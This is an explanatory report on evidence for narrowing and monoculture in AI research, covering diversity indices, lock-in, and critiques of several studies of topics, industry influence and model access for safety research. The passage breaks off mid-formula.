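# Evidence of narrowing research agendas and monoculture in AI research

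## What narrowing means in a research field, and why access to AI models raises the question

A research field narrows when its work concentrates on fewer topics or methods, or when fewer organisations decide what its members study. Economists and historians of technology have studied this for decades, in cases from typewriter keyboards to nuclear reactors. Since about 2020, several groups have looked for it in artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that nearly all researchers in the field now use one family of techniques and follow the direction set by a handful of large companies. If that direction turns out to be poor, few people may have kept developing alternatives.

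In AI safety, the research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, narrowing has become a practical question because some of the work needs frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, including those that companies have not released. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text of the models' reasoning. Nobody could have done that work on a model downloaded from the internet. The companies control these models and cannot give access to everyone who asks, so somebody has to choose among the proposals. If one body chooses for the whole field, researchers may end up concentrating on the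 questions that body prefers.

### Levels of model access, and what an access broker does

Model access means what a researcher is allowed to do with a model, and it varies widely. The most limited form is black-box access, in which the researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Fine-tuning access goes further by letting the researcher train the model a little more on chosen examples, for instance to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Access to internals means seeing the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) and perhaps the gradients, which measure how a small change in any of those numbers would change the result. The fullest access is a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which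 lets the researcher run, alter or dissect it without asking anyone.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of this into three levels of access. Above black-box access is grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning on the researcher's own data and a partial view of the internals. White-box access adds full activations and gradients and lets the researcher set the training objective. A company can provide it without handing over the weights by running the experiments on its own servers. Deeper access gives more reliable results, but it also makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model or leak its secrets. The length of access matters too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's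 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

The terms for levels of model access are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, system prompts and other records, but not to its internals. Naming what the researcher can do is safer than relying on these labels.

*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* reports that lack of access frequently limits research, and that the kind of access required varies greatly between research areas. A programme that offers only prompting therefore favours some areas over others even before anyone reviews proposals.

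An access broker is an intermediary between AI companies and outside researchers that decides or arranges who gets access to models. It might check applicants, judge their proposals and decide how much access each one gets. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested a multi-stakeholder body that would mediate researchers' access and could also decide how much to give them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) suggested that trusted third parties review researchers in advance, and cited the University of Michigan, which had been the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

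For now, the companies do much of the choosing of which researchers get access to their models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic programmes, six of which the companies ran. Companies often favour researchers whose work fits their own priorities, according to The Living Library's summary of *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024). Their control can also continue after they grant access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it. An independent access broker might reduce this control, but it might also become a single gatekeeper, leaving researchers it refuses with no other route to the model.

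### How to measure thematic diversity

Judging whether a gatekeeper narrows a field requires a measure of breadth. Thematic diversity has three parts: variety (how many topics a body of research covers), balance (how evenly researchers spread their work over them) and disparity (how different the topics are from one another). Stirling (2007) uses these terms in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, and finds the same three properties under other names in ecology, economics and energy policy. No single property is enough to measure diversity. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a slightly smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that draws 90% from one of three very different sources may well be less diverse than an even mix of three more similar ones.

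Variety is a simple count. For balance there are two common formulas, in both of which pᵢ stands for topic i's share of the work. The Herfindahl index adds up the squared shares:

H = Σ pᵢ²

With n topics it runs from 1/n, when all have equal shares, to 1, when a single topic takes everything. A higher value means more concentration, and US regulators use the same index for market shares. Shannon entropy runs the other way, with higher values for more even fields:

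S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the topic of a paper picked at random.

A field with four topics at 25% each has a Herfindahl index of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and an entropy of 2 bits. If one topic grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each, the field has narrowed without losing a topic. The index rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 and the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits.

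The Rao-Stirling index brings in disparity. For every pair of topics, multiply the two shares by the distance dᵢⱼ between the topics, then add up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ (each pair counted once)

Researchers must choose how to define the "distance" between topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, treat two AI topics as close if they often occur in the same papers. In the table below, unrelated topics have a distance of 1 and near-duplicates a distance of 0.1.

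| Field | Herfindahl | Entropy | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated topics, 25% each | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 0.375 |
| Four unrelated topics, 70/10/10/10% | 0.52 | 1.36 bits | 0.24 |
| Two unrelated topics, 50% each | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.25 |
| Four topics, 25% each, three of them near-duplicates | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 0.21 |

The last field has the lowest Rao-Stirling score of the four, even though it looks perfectly balanced. Topic boundaries are partly a matter of convention, so an analyst can raise a field's variety by splitting one topic into three, even if nobody in the field has changed what they do. The score's distance term corrects for much of that increase.

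The two middle rows are more troubling because the two indices rank them in opposite orders. The field with two equal topics is slightly more diverse by the Herfindahl index but clearly less diverse by entropy, because small topics add more to entropy. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether a field has narrowed. Stirling accepts that no single index can fix the right weights and offers the formula as a tool for trying out different ones. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that Rao-Stirling leaves unsolved how variety and balance should combine, and prefers to measure the three parts separately. A finding of narrowing is more credible if it holds under more than one index.

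All these formulas except variety use shares, so they don't measure a field's size. If a topic goes from 25 of 100 papers to 100 of 1,000, its output quadruples while its share falls from 25% to 10%. Whether that counts as neglect depends on whether the concern is the topic's share of the field or the amount of work on it.

### Fewer topics, fewer methods, fewer deciders

People use "narrowing" for at least three different changes, which seems to cause some of the disagreement about it. Researchers may work on fewer topics, which is what the indices above usually measure. They may also use the same methods on every topic. A field in which nearly everyone uses the same methods, tools or standards of success is a monoculture, even if it covers many topics. If researchers who once used a dozen techniques all switch to neural networks, and apply them to X-rays, floods and legal contracts, the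 number of topics will rise while the range of methods shrinks. The danger, as the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* explains, is that a monoculture may have no alternative ready when an unexpected defect turns up in the dominant design.

Narrowing may also mean that fewer organisations decide what the rest can do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from control of the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. It describes a 2025 exercise in which government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model. The exercise had become broader by a count of topics or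 participants, but the power to run the tests had apparently not spread.

These changes can reinforce one another, but they need not occur together. For example, one funder could support twenty rival approaches, and a hundred independent laboratories could all compete on the same leaderboard. A study that finds AI topics concentrating therefore supports the case against a single gatekeeper only if there is also evidence that concentrated decisions lead to concentrated topics or methods.

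### Lock-in: the case of the light-water reactor

A field that has narrowed can widen again if the dominant approach is easy to leave. Lock-in means that the approach is hard to leave even after people know its flaws. The standard example among energy technologies is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

Gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Light water reactors came to dominate the market instead, largely for non-technical reasons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan writes that the US Navy had adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines, which gave the design a long head start when utilities began to order power stations. Cowan also reports that experts considered light water inferior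 to other designs.

Economists call this mechanism increasing returns. Each adoption of a design makes the next more attractive, because suppliers, trained engineers and operating experience build up around it. Suppose design A is worth 5 to a buyer, design B is worth 7, and each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value. With no earlier adopters, everyone buys B. But if a navy has already bought thirty of A, the next buyer compares 5 + 3 = 8 with 7 and picks A, and so does every later buyer, by a growing margin. They would all be better off if they had started together on B, but no one gains by being the first to choose it.

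Research has its own equivalents of suppliers and trained engineers: software, datasets, courses, and reviewers who know what a good result looks like. An idea can also get a head start because it suits the hardware that happens to be available, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

The claim that gas-cooled reactors were better than light-water reactors rests on engineering judgement, because gas-cooled reactors never received the same money and practice and so never had the same chance to improve. Arguments about AI have the same weakness. An approach may dominate because it is locked in or because it is the best one, and its dominance alone doesn't show which.

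### When convergence is healthy

When chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, in the late eighteenth century, their field became less diverse and much better. The OECD essay concedes that the concentration of AI research on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) might likewise just mean less effort wasted on dead ends, and that nobody has measured the harm from the lost diversity. It also lists three benefits of keeping alternatives: something to fall back on, tools for users whom the dominant approach serves badly, and ideas to recombine. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older approach.

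Stirling is blunt about the price. To diversify on purpose is to put resources into options that one rates lower, and it can also cost accountability, common standards and economies of scale. Stirling writes the total value of a portfolio as the value of its parts plus a weight, δ, times its diversity. Suppose a funder rates one research direction at 10 and a quite different one at 6, and gives the better one a share p of the budget. The value is then

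V = 10p + 6(1 − p) + δp(1 − p)

If δ is 4 or less, V is highest when the better direction gets all the effort, so convergence is correct. If δ is 10, the best split is 70 percent to the better direction and 30 percent to the other. Much of the disagreement over narrowing is about the size of δ, which nobody knows, and the rest is about the values of the two directions, set here at 10 and 6.

Those ratings deserve at least as much suspicion as δ. Chemists could drop phlogiston with some confidence because they had weighed substances before and after burning, but a body that decides on model access has to rate proposals before the experiments have been run. If it admits a weak proposal, the poor results will reveal the mistake, but a strong proposal that it refuses produces no results, so the low rating stands unless the researcher has another way to reach the model.

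## What counts of topics in published papers show

Published papers show what researchers worked on, but not what they would have worked on with more money or better access. Since 2020, four groups have used papers to estimate whether AI research is getting narrower. One found that the diversity of topics had plateaued, one that it had fallen steadily, one that it had not changed, and one that there had been a rapid shift towards language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Much of the disagreement arises because the groups collected different papers and defined topics differently.

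### From abstracts to topics

Klinger and colleagues made the first large estimate. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review. Authors file each paper under one or more categories. Four of these make up the core of AI: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and two machine-learning categories, one in computer science and one in statistics. Together, the four contained just under 89,000 papers.

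Many AI papers are in categories outside the core ones, such as computer vision. To find them, the team listed the 20 terms most typical of each core category, added words that appear in similar contexts, and searched the remaining abstracts for those with many of these terms. A loose cut-off let in economics papers, which also discuss agents and preferences, so the team tightened it for the categories with the most generic vocabulary. The final collection had about 110,000 papers. It probably still missed some work on images and language, because when the team traced citations to and from a sample of 10,000 of its papers, the papers outside the collection that cited the sample tended to be about subjects such as machine translation and object detection.

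An algorithm called topSBM then sorted the words of the abstracts into topics. It treats papers and words as a network and groups words that tend to occur in the same papers. It produced 750 topics, of which the team removed 193. Each topic is a cluster of words, such as "clinical, patients, medical, patient, healthcare". Some clusters describe an application, such as epidemics, while others describe a method, such as recurrent neural networks, or a piece of hardware. The resulting measure of "thematic diversity" therefore combines subjects and methods, and a change in either affects it.

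The team measured diversity in three ways: balance, the Rao-Stirling index and the Weitzman measure. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has. The team calculated each measure with three settings, which varied details such as the formula for distance, producing nine series in all.

### A rise after 2012 and a plateau from about 2017

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012, when a deep-learning system called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest. Both stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and levelled off earlier, except in one setting, where it kept rising until a drop in 2020, which the team suspects came from having only part of that year's papers. Deep learning seems to have broadened AI research at first, as people tried it on one problem after another.

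The method could have produced the plateau. Most AI papers are recent, so a topic model fitted to all of them at once may favour recent themes. To check, the team drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020 and fitted a different topic model, LDA, twenty times with between 200 and 400 topics. It also ran LDA on 50,000 papers from the original collection, and it rebuilt the collection using citation links instead of vocabulary. Each check showed the same general pattern of a rise in the mid-2010s, then stagnation and in some cases decline, though some of the Weitzman series again differed.

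These checks make the plateau believable, but they don't measure its size. To plot all the settings on one chart, the team rescaled each series by its own average and spread, so a dip on the chart could be large or trivial. The plateau also lasts less than four years. This evidence supports "stagnated" but falls a little short of "narrowed". The team also concedes that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a fast-growing field.

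The team found another sign of narrowing when it linked topics that occur in the same papers and compared the network for 2013–2016 with the one for 2019–2020. The average number of steps from one topic to another fell from 5.8 to 5.2, and the longest path fell from 14 steps to 12. Topics had moved closer together, which lowers disparity. Some of this may be due to growth, since any two topics have more chances to appear in the same paper in a larger collection.

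### Whether companies are narrower than universities

A larger set of papers usually covers more topics, so the team compared companies with everyone else using equal samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. One sample came from papers with at least one company author and the other from papers with none. The team repeated this 30 times for each of nine combinations of measure and setting. The company papers were less diverse in all nine.

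That result is clear, but it doesn't show that being a company makes an organisation's research narrower. A few large firms wrote many of the company papers, while the rest came from a wide range of institutions. Papers from any small group of institutions, such as Switzerland's universities, might also be narrower than papers from everywhere else.

It is fairer to compare organisation with organisation, which the team did with a regression on the 188 organisations that had at least 75 AI papers. Each organisation appears once for 2018, 2019 and 2020, which gives 564 observations:

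diversity = α + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(papers) + β₃ × year + error

"Company" is 1 for a firm and 0 for anything else, so β₁ is the gap between a firm and another organisation with the same output in the same year. The t-value is the estimated gap divided by its standard error. If it lies between about −2 and 2, chance could easily have produced the gap. The t-values for β₁ were:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
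|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | −0.99 | −1.79 | −1.67 |
| Weitzman | 0.69 | −0.15 | −4.41 |
| Rao-Stirling | −1.28 | −0.32 | −3.66 |

Eight of the nine coefficients are negative, but only two are clearly different from zero. The published table marks every coefficient with at least one star, which its key defines as a p-value below 0.1. But one coefficient has a t-value of −0.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.88, so the single stars must be a mistake.

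The paper also reports versions with organisation fixed effects, which give every organisation its own baseline, and describes the company effect as stronger in them. These versions can't estimate a company effect, because every company in the data was a company in all three years. Adding 1 to β₁ and subtracting 1 from every company's baseline leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't separate β₁ from the baselines, and the printed number depends on which of these equivalent solutions the software picks. With these versions included, half of the 18 company coefficients have t-values below 1 in absolute value.

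The organisation-level evidence that companies in general do narrower research is therefore weak. The paper's summary is more careful and attributes the gap to a few prolific, narrowly focused technology companies.

The baselines are still useful for comparing universities. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford ranked among the narrowest organisations in the data, along with Google and Microsoft. The team urges caution because most of the error margins are very wide. The ranking may also be misleading because all six publish a great deal. The regression predicts that diversity keeps rising with the logarithm of output, but a balance index has a ceiling, so the most prolific organisations may fall short of the prediction without being narrow in any ordinary sense. If the ranking is right, though, breadth differs more between prestigious institutions and the rest than between business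 and academia. An access broker that chose researchers in place of companies but favoured famous universities might therefore add little breadth.

Diversity inside organisations tended to rise over the three years, although only two of the 18 estimates reach a t-value of 2. This can happen while diversity across the whole field stays the same or falls. For example, four laboratories might start out studying one subject each, with one on vision, one on logic, one on planning and one on speech. If all four later divide their time between vision and speech, each laboratory covers two topics instead of one, but the field covers two instead of four.

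Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems, graphics processors and deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and reward). Universities did relatively more on medical imaging, epidemics, law and ethics, and older techniques such as swarm optimisation. Companies were also over-represented in safety-related research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

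### How company research might steer everyone else

Companies accounted for about a tenth of all participations in AI papers, and their share had not grown enough to narrow the field by itself. The team therefore looked for indirect influence, starting with citations. Papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the others, although the medians were 1 and 0.

Papers with company involvement might be cited more because companies work on popular topics. To account for this, the team fitted a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which a coefficient b multiplies the expected count by e^b. Without controls for topic, company involvement had a coefficient of 0.90, which was associated with about 2.5 times the citations. With detailed controls for topic, the coefficient was 0.76, or about 2.1 times. Popular topics explain only a small part of the advantage. Better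 papers, famous names or more usable code might explain the rest, but the regression can't separate these explanations.

A citation of a company's paper also doesn't show that the citing researchers have adopted the company's agenda. A hospital team that cites Google for a neural network may be applying it to a disease that nobody at Google studies. Citations like this would show one method spreading across many subjects.

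Collaboration is the other route, and about 60% of the company papers also had an author from a university or other educational institution. The ten institutions that worked most with companies averaged 23.4 citations per AI paper, while those ranked below 500th on this measure averaged 10.3. The five closest partners were Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Georgia Tech, and four of these are the universities that looked narrow in the regression.

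Companies may have drawn these universities towards deep learning by offering data and computing power. They may also have picked partners who were already doing deep learning. Finding out would require following the same researchers before and after they collaborate with a company or move into industry. Klinger and colleagues propose such studies and say that their own analysis is descriptive and does not establish what companies caused.

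### Computer science papers have become more alike

The papers in that study date from before ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science, 530,000 in physics and 280,000 in mathematics. They measured how much two randomly chosen papers differ in the technical terms they use, rather than sorting papers into topics.

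Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Treat each paper as a list of terms with the share of all term uses that each makes up. Call the lists for two papers P and Q, and let M be their average. With S for Shannon entropy in bits,

JS divergence = S(M) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

Suppose one paper uses only the terms "neural network" and "dataset", equally often, and another uses only "dataset" and "theorem", equally often. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average has shares of ¼, ½ and ¼ and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The divergence is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the distance is its square root, about 0.71. The distance ranges from 0 for papers with identical shares to 1 for papers with no terms in common.

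For each year and discipline, the team drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and averaged their distances. Two random papers share few terms, so the averages are close to 1, at around 0.98. In computer science the average fell by 0.016 over the decade, at a nearly constant rate. Up to 2022 it fell by about 0.0019 a year, compared with 0.0003 in physics and 0.0002 in mathematics. The fall in computer science may have slowed a little after 2022, but the evidence for this is statistically fragile. The fall began long before ChatGPT was available, so language models as a writing tool did not start it.

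A fall of 0.016 is larger than it looks because the scale is compressed near 1. If the terms that two papers share take up the same fraction of each, the divergence, which is the distance squared, is 1 minus that fraction. A distance of 0.98 then means an overlap of about 4%, because 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, and a distance of 0.964 means about 7%. By this rough conversion, two random computer science papers had nearly twice as much technical vocabulary in common in 2025 as in 2015.

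### What else could have made the papers more alike

The most obvious alternative explanation is that AI now makes up more of computer science. If a share a of the discipline's papers are about AI, two random papers will both be about AI with probability a². Suppose that pairs of AI papers have an average distance of 0.94 and all other pairs 0.98. If a rises from 30% to 70%, the proportion of AI pairs rises from 9% to 49%, and the overall average falls from about 0.976 to 0.960. These figures are invented, but they show that growth in AI's share could produce the whole observed fall even if AI papers became no more alike.

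The team's ranking of common terms fits this account. "Large language models" was not among the thousand most common computer science terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025. "Deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st, while "data mining" dropped from 85th to 239th and "image processing" from 133rd to 491st. Bekkerman and colleagues explain the trend as computer science gathering around deep learning and generative AI. That would be a narrowing of computer science, but it would not show whether AI research itself has narrowed. The team does not report the same calculation for AI papers alone, which would help answer that question.

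Longer papers are a weaker explanation. A long paper has room for more terms and so will overlap more with others, whatever its subject. The team's fitted trends imply that the average computer science paper grew by about 1,800 words over the decade. But physics and mathematics papers grew by about 2,000 words each, and their distances barely changed. Vocabulary growth supports the explanation slightly better, since the number of different words per paper rose by about 650 in computer science and 370 in physics. Even so, physics had more than half of computer science's growth in vocabulary but only about a seventh of its fall in distance.

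Standardised format is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the measured drop in diversity. In the health and life sciences, the team first found a drop that steepened after 2022. It then noticed that more and more papers contained the same standard phrases about licences, ethics approval and authors' contributions. Most of the drop disappeared when the team removed 105 phrases such as "creative commons" and "informed consent".

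The team did not filter the computer science papers in this way, which have also become more standardised. The share of papers that followed a common order of five sections, from abstract to references, rose from 25% to 55%. The average reference list grew from 682 words to 1,261. Conference names are among the terms that climbed most. "Neural information processing systems", the full name of NeurIPS, went from 107th place to 15th, and "association for computational linguistics" went from 519th to 86th. These names appear mostly in reference lists and page headers, so a paper on robot arms and one on legal contracts will look more similar if both cite work from NeurIPS.

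Shared references suggest that researchers draw on the same body of work. This is evidence that their sources and perhaps their methods are similar, but not that their subjects are. Repeating the analysis without the reference lists would show how much of the decline remains.

### Why a count of labels can stay flat

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI research "is broadening, not converging". The system of the same name uses a language model to summarise new AI papers. Between May 2023 and April 2026 it processed 13,388 papers and gave each about three topic labels. The entropy of the labels stayed around 7.9 bits, ranging from 6.9 to 8.6, and new labels appeared every month.

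An entropy of 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, suggests that the papers are very diverse, but they are not a fair sample of AI research. They come from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a list on which users of an AI-sharing site pick and vote for notable work, and they amount to 2–3% of what appears on arXiv. The papers with the most unusual combinations of topics got twice the median number of votes. If users also prefer novelty when they choose what to list, the list could stay varied while the field as a whole became more uniform.

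The same collection can also look scattered or concentrated depending on how finely the labels divide it. The language model could write any label, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. New terminology will also produce new labels even if the work is familiar. For its monthly reports, the system merges the labels into roughly 20 clusters, and 20 clusters can't have an entropy above 4.3 bits. The five largest merged topics were large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise step by step), multimodal language models and reinforcement learning. Their counts add up to 56% of the papers, with some papers in more than one topic.

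The monthly sample also grew, from 259 papers to a peak of 923. Larger samples include more rare labels, which tends to raise entropy, so entropy could stay flat even if topic diversity fell. Du and colleagues would need to draw the same number of papers each month to rule this out.

Their data also show researchers converging on one method. The share of reinforcement learning papers that mentioned a training technique called GRPO reached about 65% by early 2025. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had led in mid-2024 with about 25%. An index of topics would not show this change, because all of these papers remain under "reinforcement learning".

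Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, avoid the problem of a curated list by extracting keywords from the 80,814 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers at the five conferences rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from 128 to 2,101 over the same period, or from about 1.5% to 11% of the total.

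Reinforcement learning had nearly nine times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share hardly changed, at around 6%. The number of machine translation papers at the computational linguistics conference ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, so the topic's share has fallen as the conference expanded.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer dominant themes, most of all at ACL, where the five largest topics take a growing share of papers. But they do not calculate a diversity index, and fast growth in two topics doesn't prove that a field has narrowed overall. NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, is a counterexample in their own data, because established areas there, such as optimisation and graph neural networks, lost share but still produce many papers. New specialities have also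 emerged within language-model research. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, went from one paper in 2023 to 97 in 2025.

A keyword can name a subject or a method. Someone who built a translation system in 2019 would probably have chosen the keyword "machine translation", while today the same person might choose "large language models" for work on the same subject. Part of the surge in that keyword therefore likely reflects the spread of a method rather than a change in what researchers study.

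### Scientists who use AI are a different case

The most widely cited figures on AI and narrowing come from research on other sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where most researchers who develop AI methods publish. They asked whether scientists who use AI as a tool concentrate on the same topics, not whether AI researchers do.

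A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Another model converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The team then drew 1,000 papers at a time and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper, which they call the "knowledge extent". The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

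Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The team stresses the paradox that using AI benefits individual scientists but may narrow the range of science as a whole. It found that AI use was heaviest where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding seemed to matter little.

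The paper's summary goes further than this and says that AI "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. But the study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, not science before and after AI. Fewer than 1% of papers use AI, so the total range of topics could have stayed the same or grown. Papers that share any technique may also lie closer together because their abstracts share the words for it. Running the same test on papers that use, for example, electron microscopes would help check this. The measure is also fragile because it relies on the distance to the single farthest paper, although the team repeated the draw 1,000 times and also found lower entropy among the AI papers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

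Other evidence points against narrowing. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structures were previously unknown grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Scientists moved towards the less-studied proteins, but early drug development did not follow. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel on average, though the effect depends heavily on how scientists adopt it.

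These results may be compatible. If scientists use AI where data are plentiful, they will crowd into well-measured subjects. AlphaFold instead supplied predictions for proteins that had no structural data, which gave researchers a reason to study something new. For AI research itself, the comparison suggests at most that the resources available to researchers affect what they study.

### What would make the measures comparable

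The studies of AI research differ in corpus, period, unit and formula all at once, so nobody can tell which difference produces which result. Most of this could be fixed with existing data. The simplest step would be to calculate two standard indices, the Herfindahl index and entropy, for the five conferences in each year from 2017 to 2025. Anyone could do this, because Khanbayov and Kurban have published the topic labels for every paper in their collection. Drawing the same number of papers from each year would keep growth from distorting the result, and the 2,445 papers from 2017 are enough for this.

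Giving each paper two labels, one for its subject and one for its method, would help even more. A paper that uses a language model to check contracts would count under "law" and under "language models". Researchers could then measure diversity of subjects and diversity of methods separately, and a monoculture would show up as low diversity of methods. None of the existing studies of AI research can reliably detect a monoculture, because their topics mix subjects with methods.

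The analyst should also choose the topic labels in advance, at two or three levels of detail. If diversity falls with 20 broad topics and rises with 500 narrow ones, then researchers are crowding into a few areas and specialising within them, and the report should include both findings. For measures based on wording, the analyst should remove reference lists and standard phrases from papers in every discipline, and calculate distances within AI as well as across computer science. Running the same method on physics and mathematics could serve as a check, since a method that finds narrowing in every field is probably measuring a change in how people write papers.

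A topic's share of papers should appear next to the number of papers, since the number may matter more for a small topic. Klinger and colleagues suggest looking for a minimum level of activity below which a line of research can't sustain itself. Nobody has estimated that level for any topic in AI, and without it even a perfect diversity index couldn't show which alternatives are close to dying out.

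## Industry's share of computing power, papers and citations

Companies build nearly all leading AI models, but universities write most of the papers. If companies are narrowing the field, they must be doing it mainly by influencing what other people study. They could do this through the models and software that everyone builds on, or through funding, hiring and prestige. The evidence that companies dominate computing power is strong, but the evidence that this narrows research is much weaker.

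### Companies lead in models, universities in papers

Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report takes its counts from the research group Epoch AI, which classes models as notable if, for example, they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. Of the other eight models, companies and universities produced five together, other organisations produced two, and a university working alone produced one. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) accounted for 44% of the total.

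Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and keeps adding to the list, so the counts are approximate. The online summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 59 notable models for the United States in 2025, whereas the full chapter gives 50. But no plausible revision would bring the universities' count close to the companies'.

Companies also publish less about how they build their models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models were released with open-source training code as without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their largest models. An outside researcher who finds odd behaviour in such a model will struggle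 to tell whether it came from the data or the training method. The causes of a model's behaviour are therefore easier to study in open models, which are usually not the most capable.

In 2024 universities produced 68.1% of AI publications whose authors' institutions were known, government bodies 12.4% and companies 11.5%. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This drop may not reflect a loss of influence, because the six appear to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, which Stanford HAI counts separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 papers and Microsoft to five. The ranking for 2024 may also change as citations accumulate.

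Preprints give a more detailed picture. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category between 2021 and 2025. They had a language model sort the papers by the authors' institutions, and it agreed with a manual check on 93 of 100 test papers. It could not classify about a third of the collection. For each year, Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these unclassified papers by hand and assumed that the rest had the same mix. Dividing their adjusted counts by each year's total gives these shares:

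| Year | Papers | Universities only | Companies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 64% | 9% | 28% |

The number of papers more than tripled, but the split between universities and companies hardly changed. The manual checks have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a sample of 50, and unclassified papers made up 37% of the 2025 total, so the university share for that year could be off by about five points. The checks could therefore have missed a small shift toward companies, though not a large one.

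Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that the divide between universities and companies is deepening. They divide the actual share of mixed papers by the share that would result if authors teamed up at random. If a fraction p of all authors work for companies and the rest for universities, a random team of k authors is mixed with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

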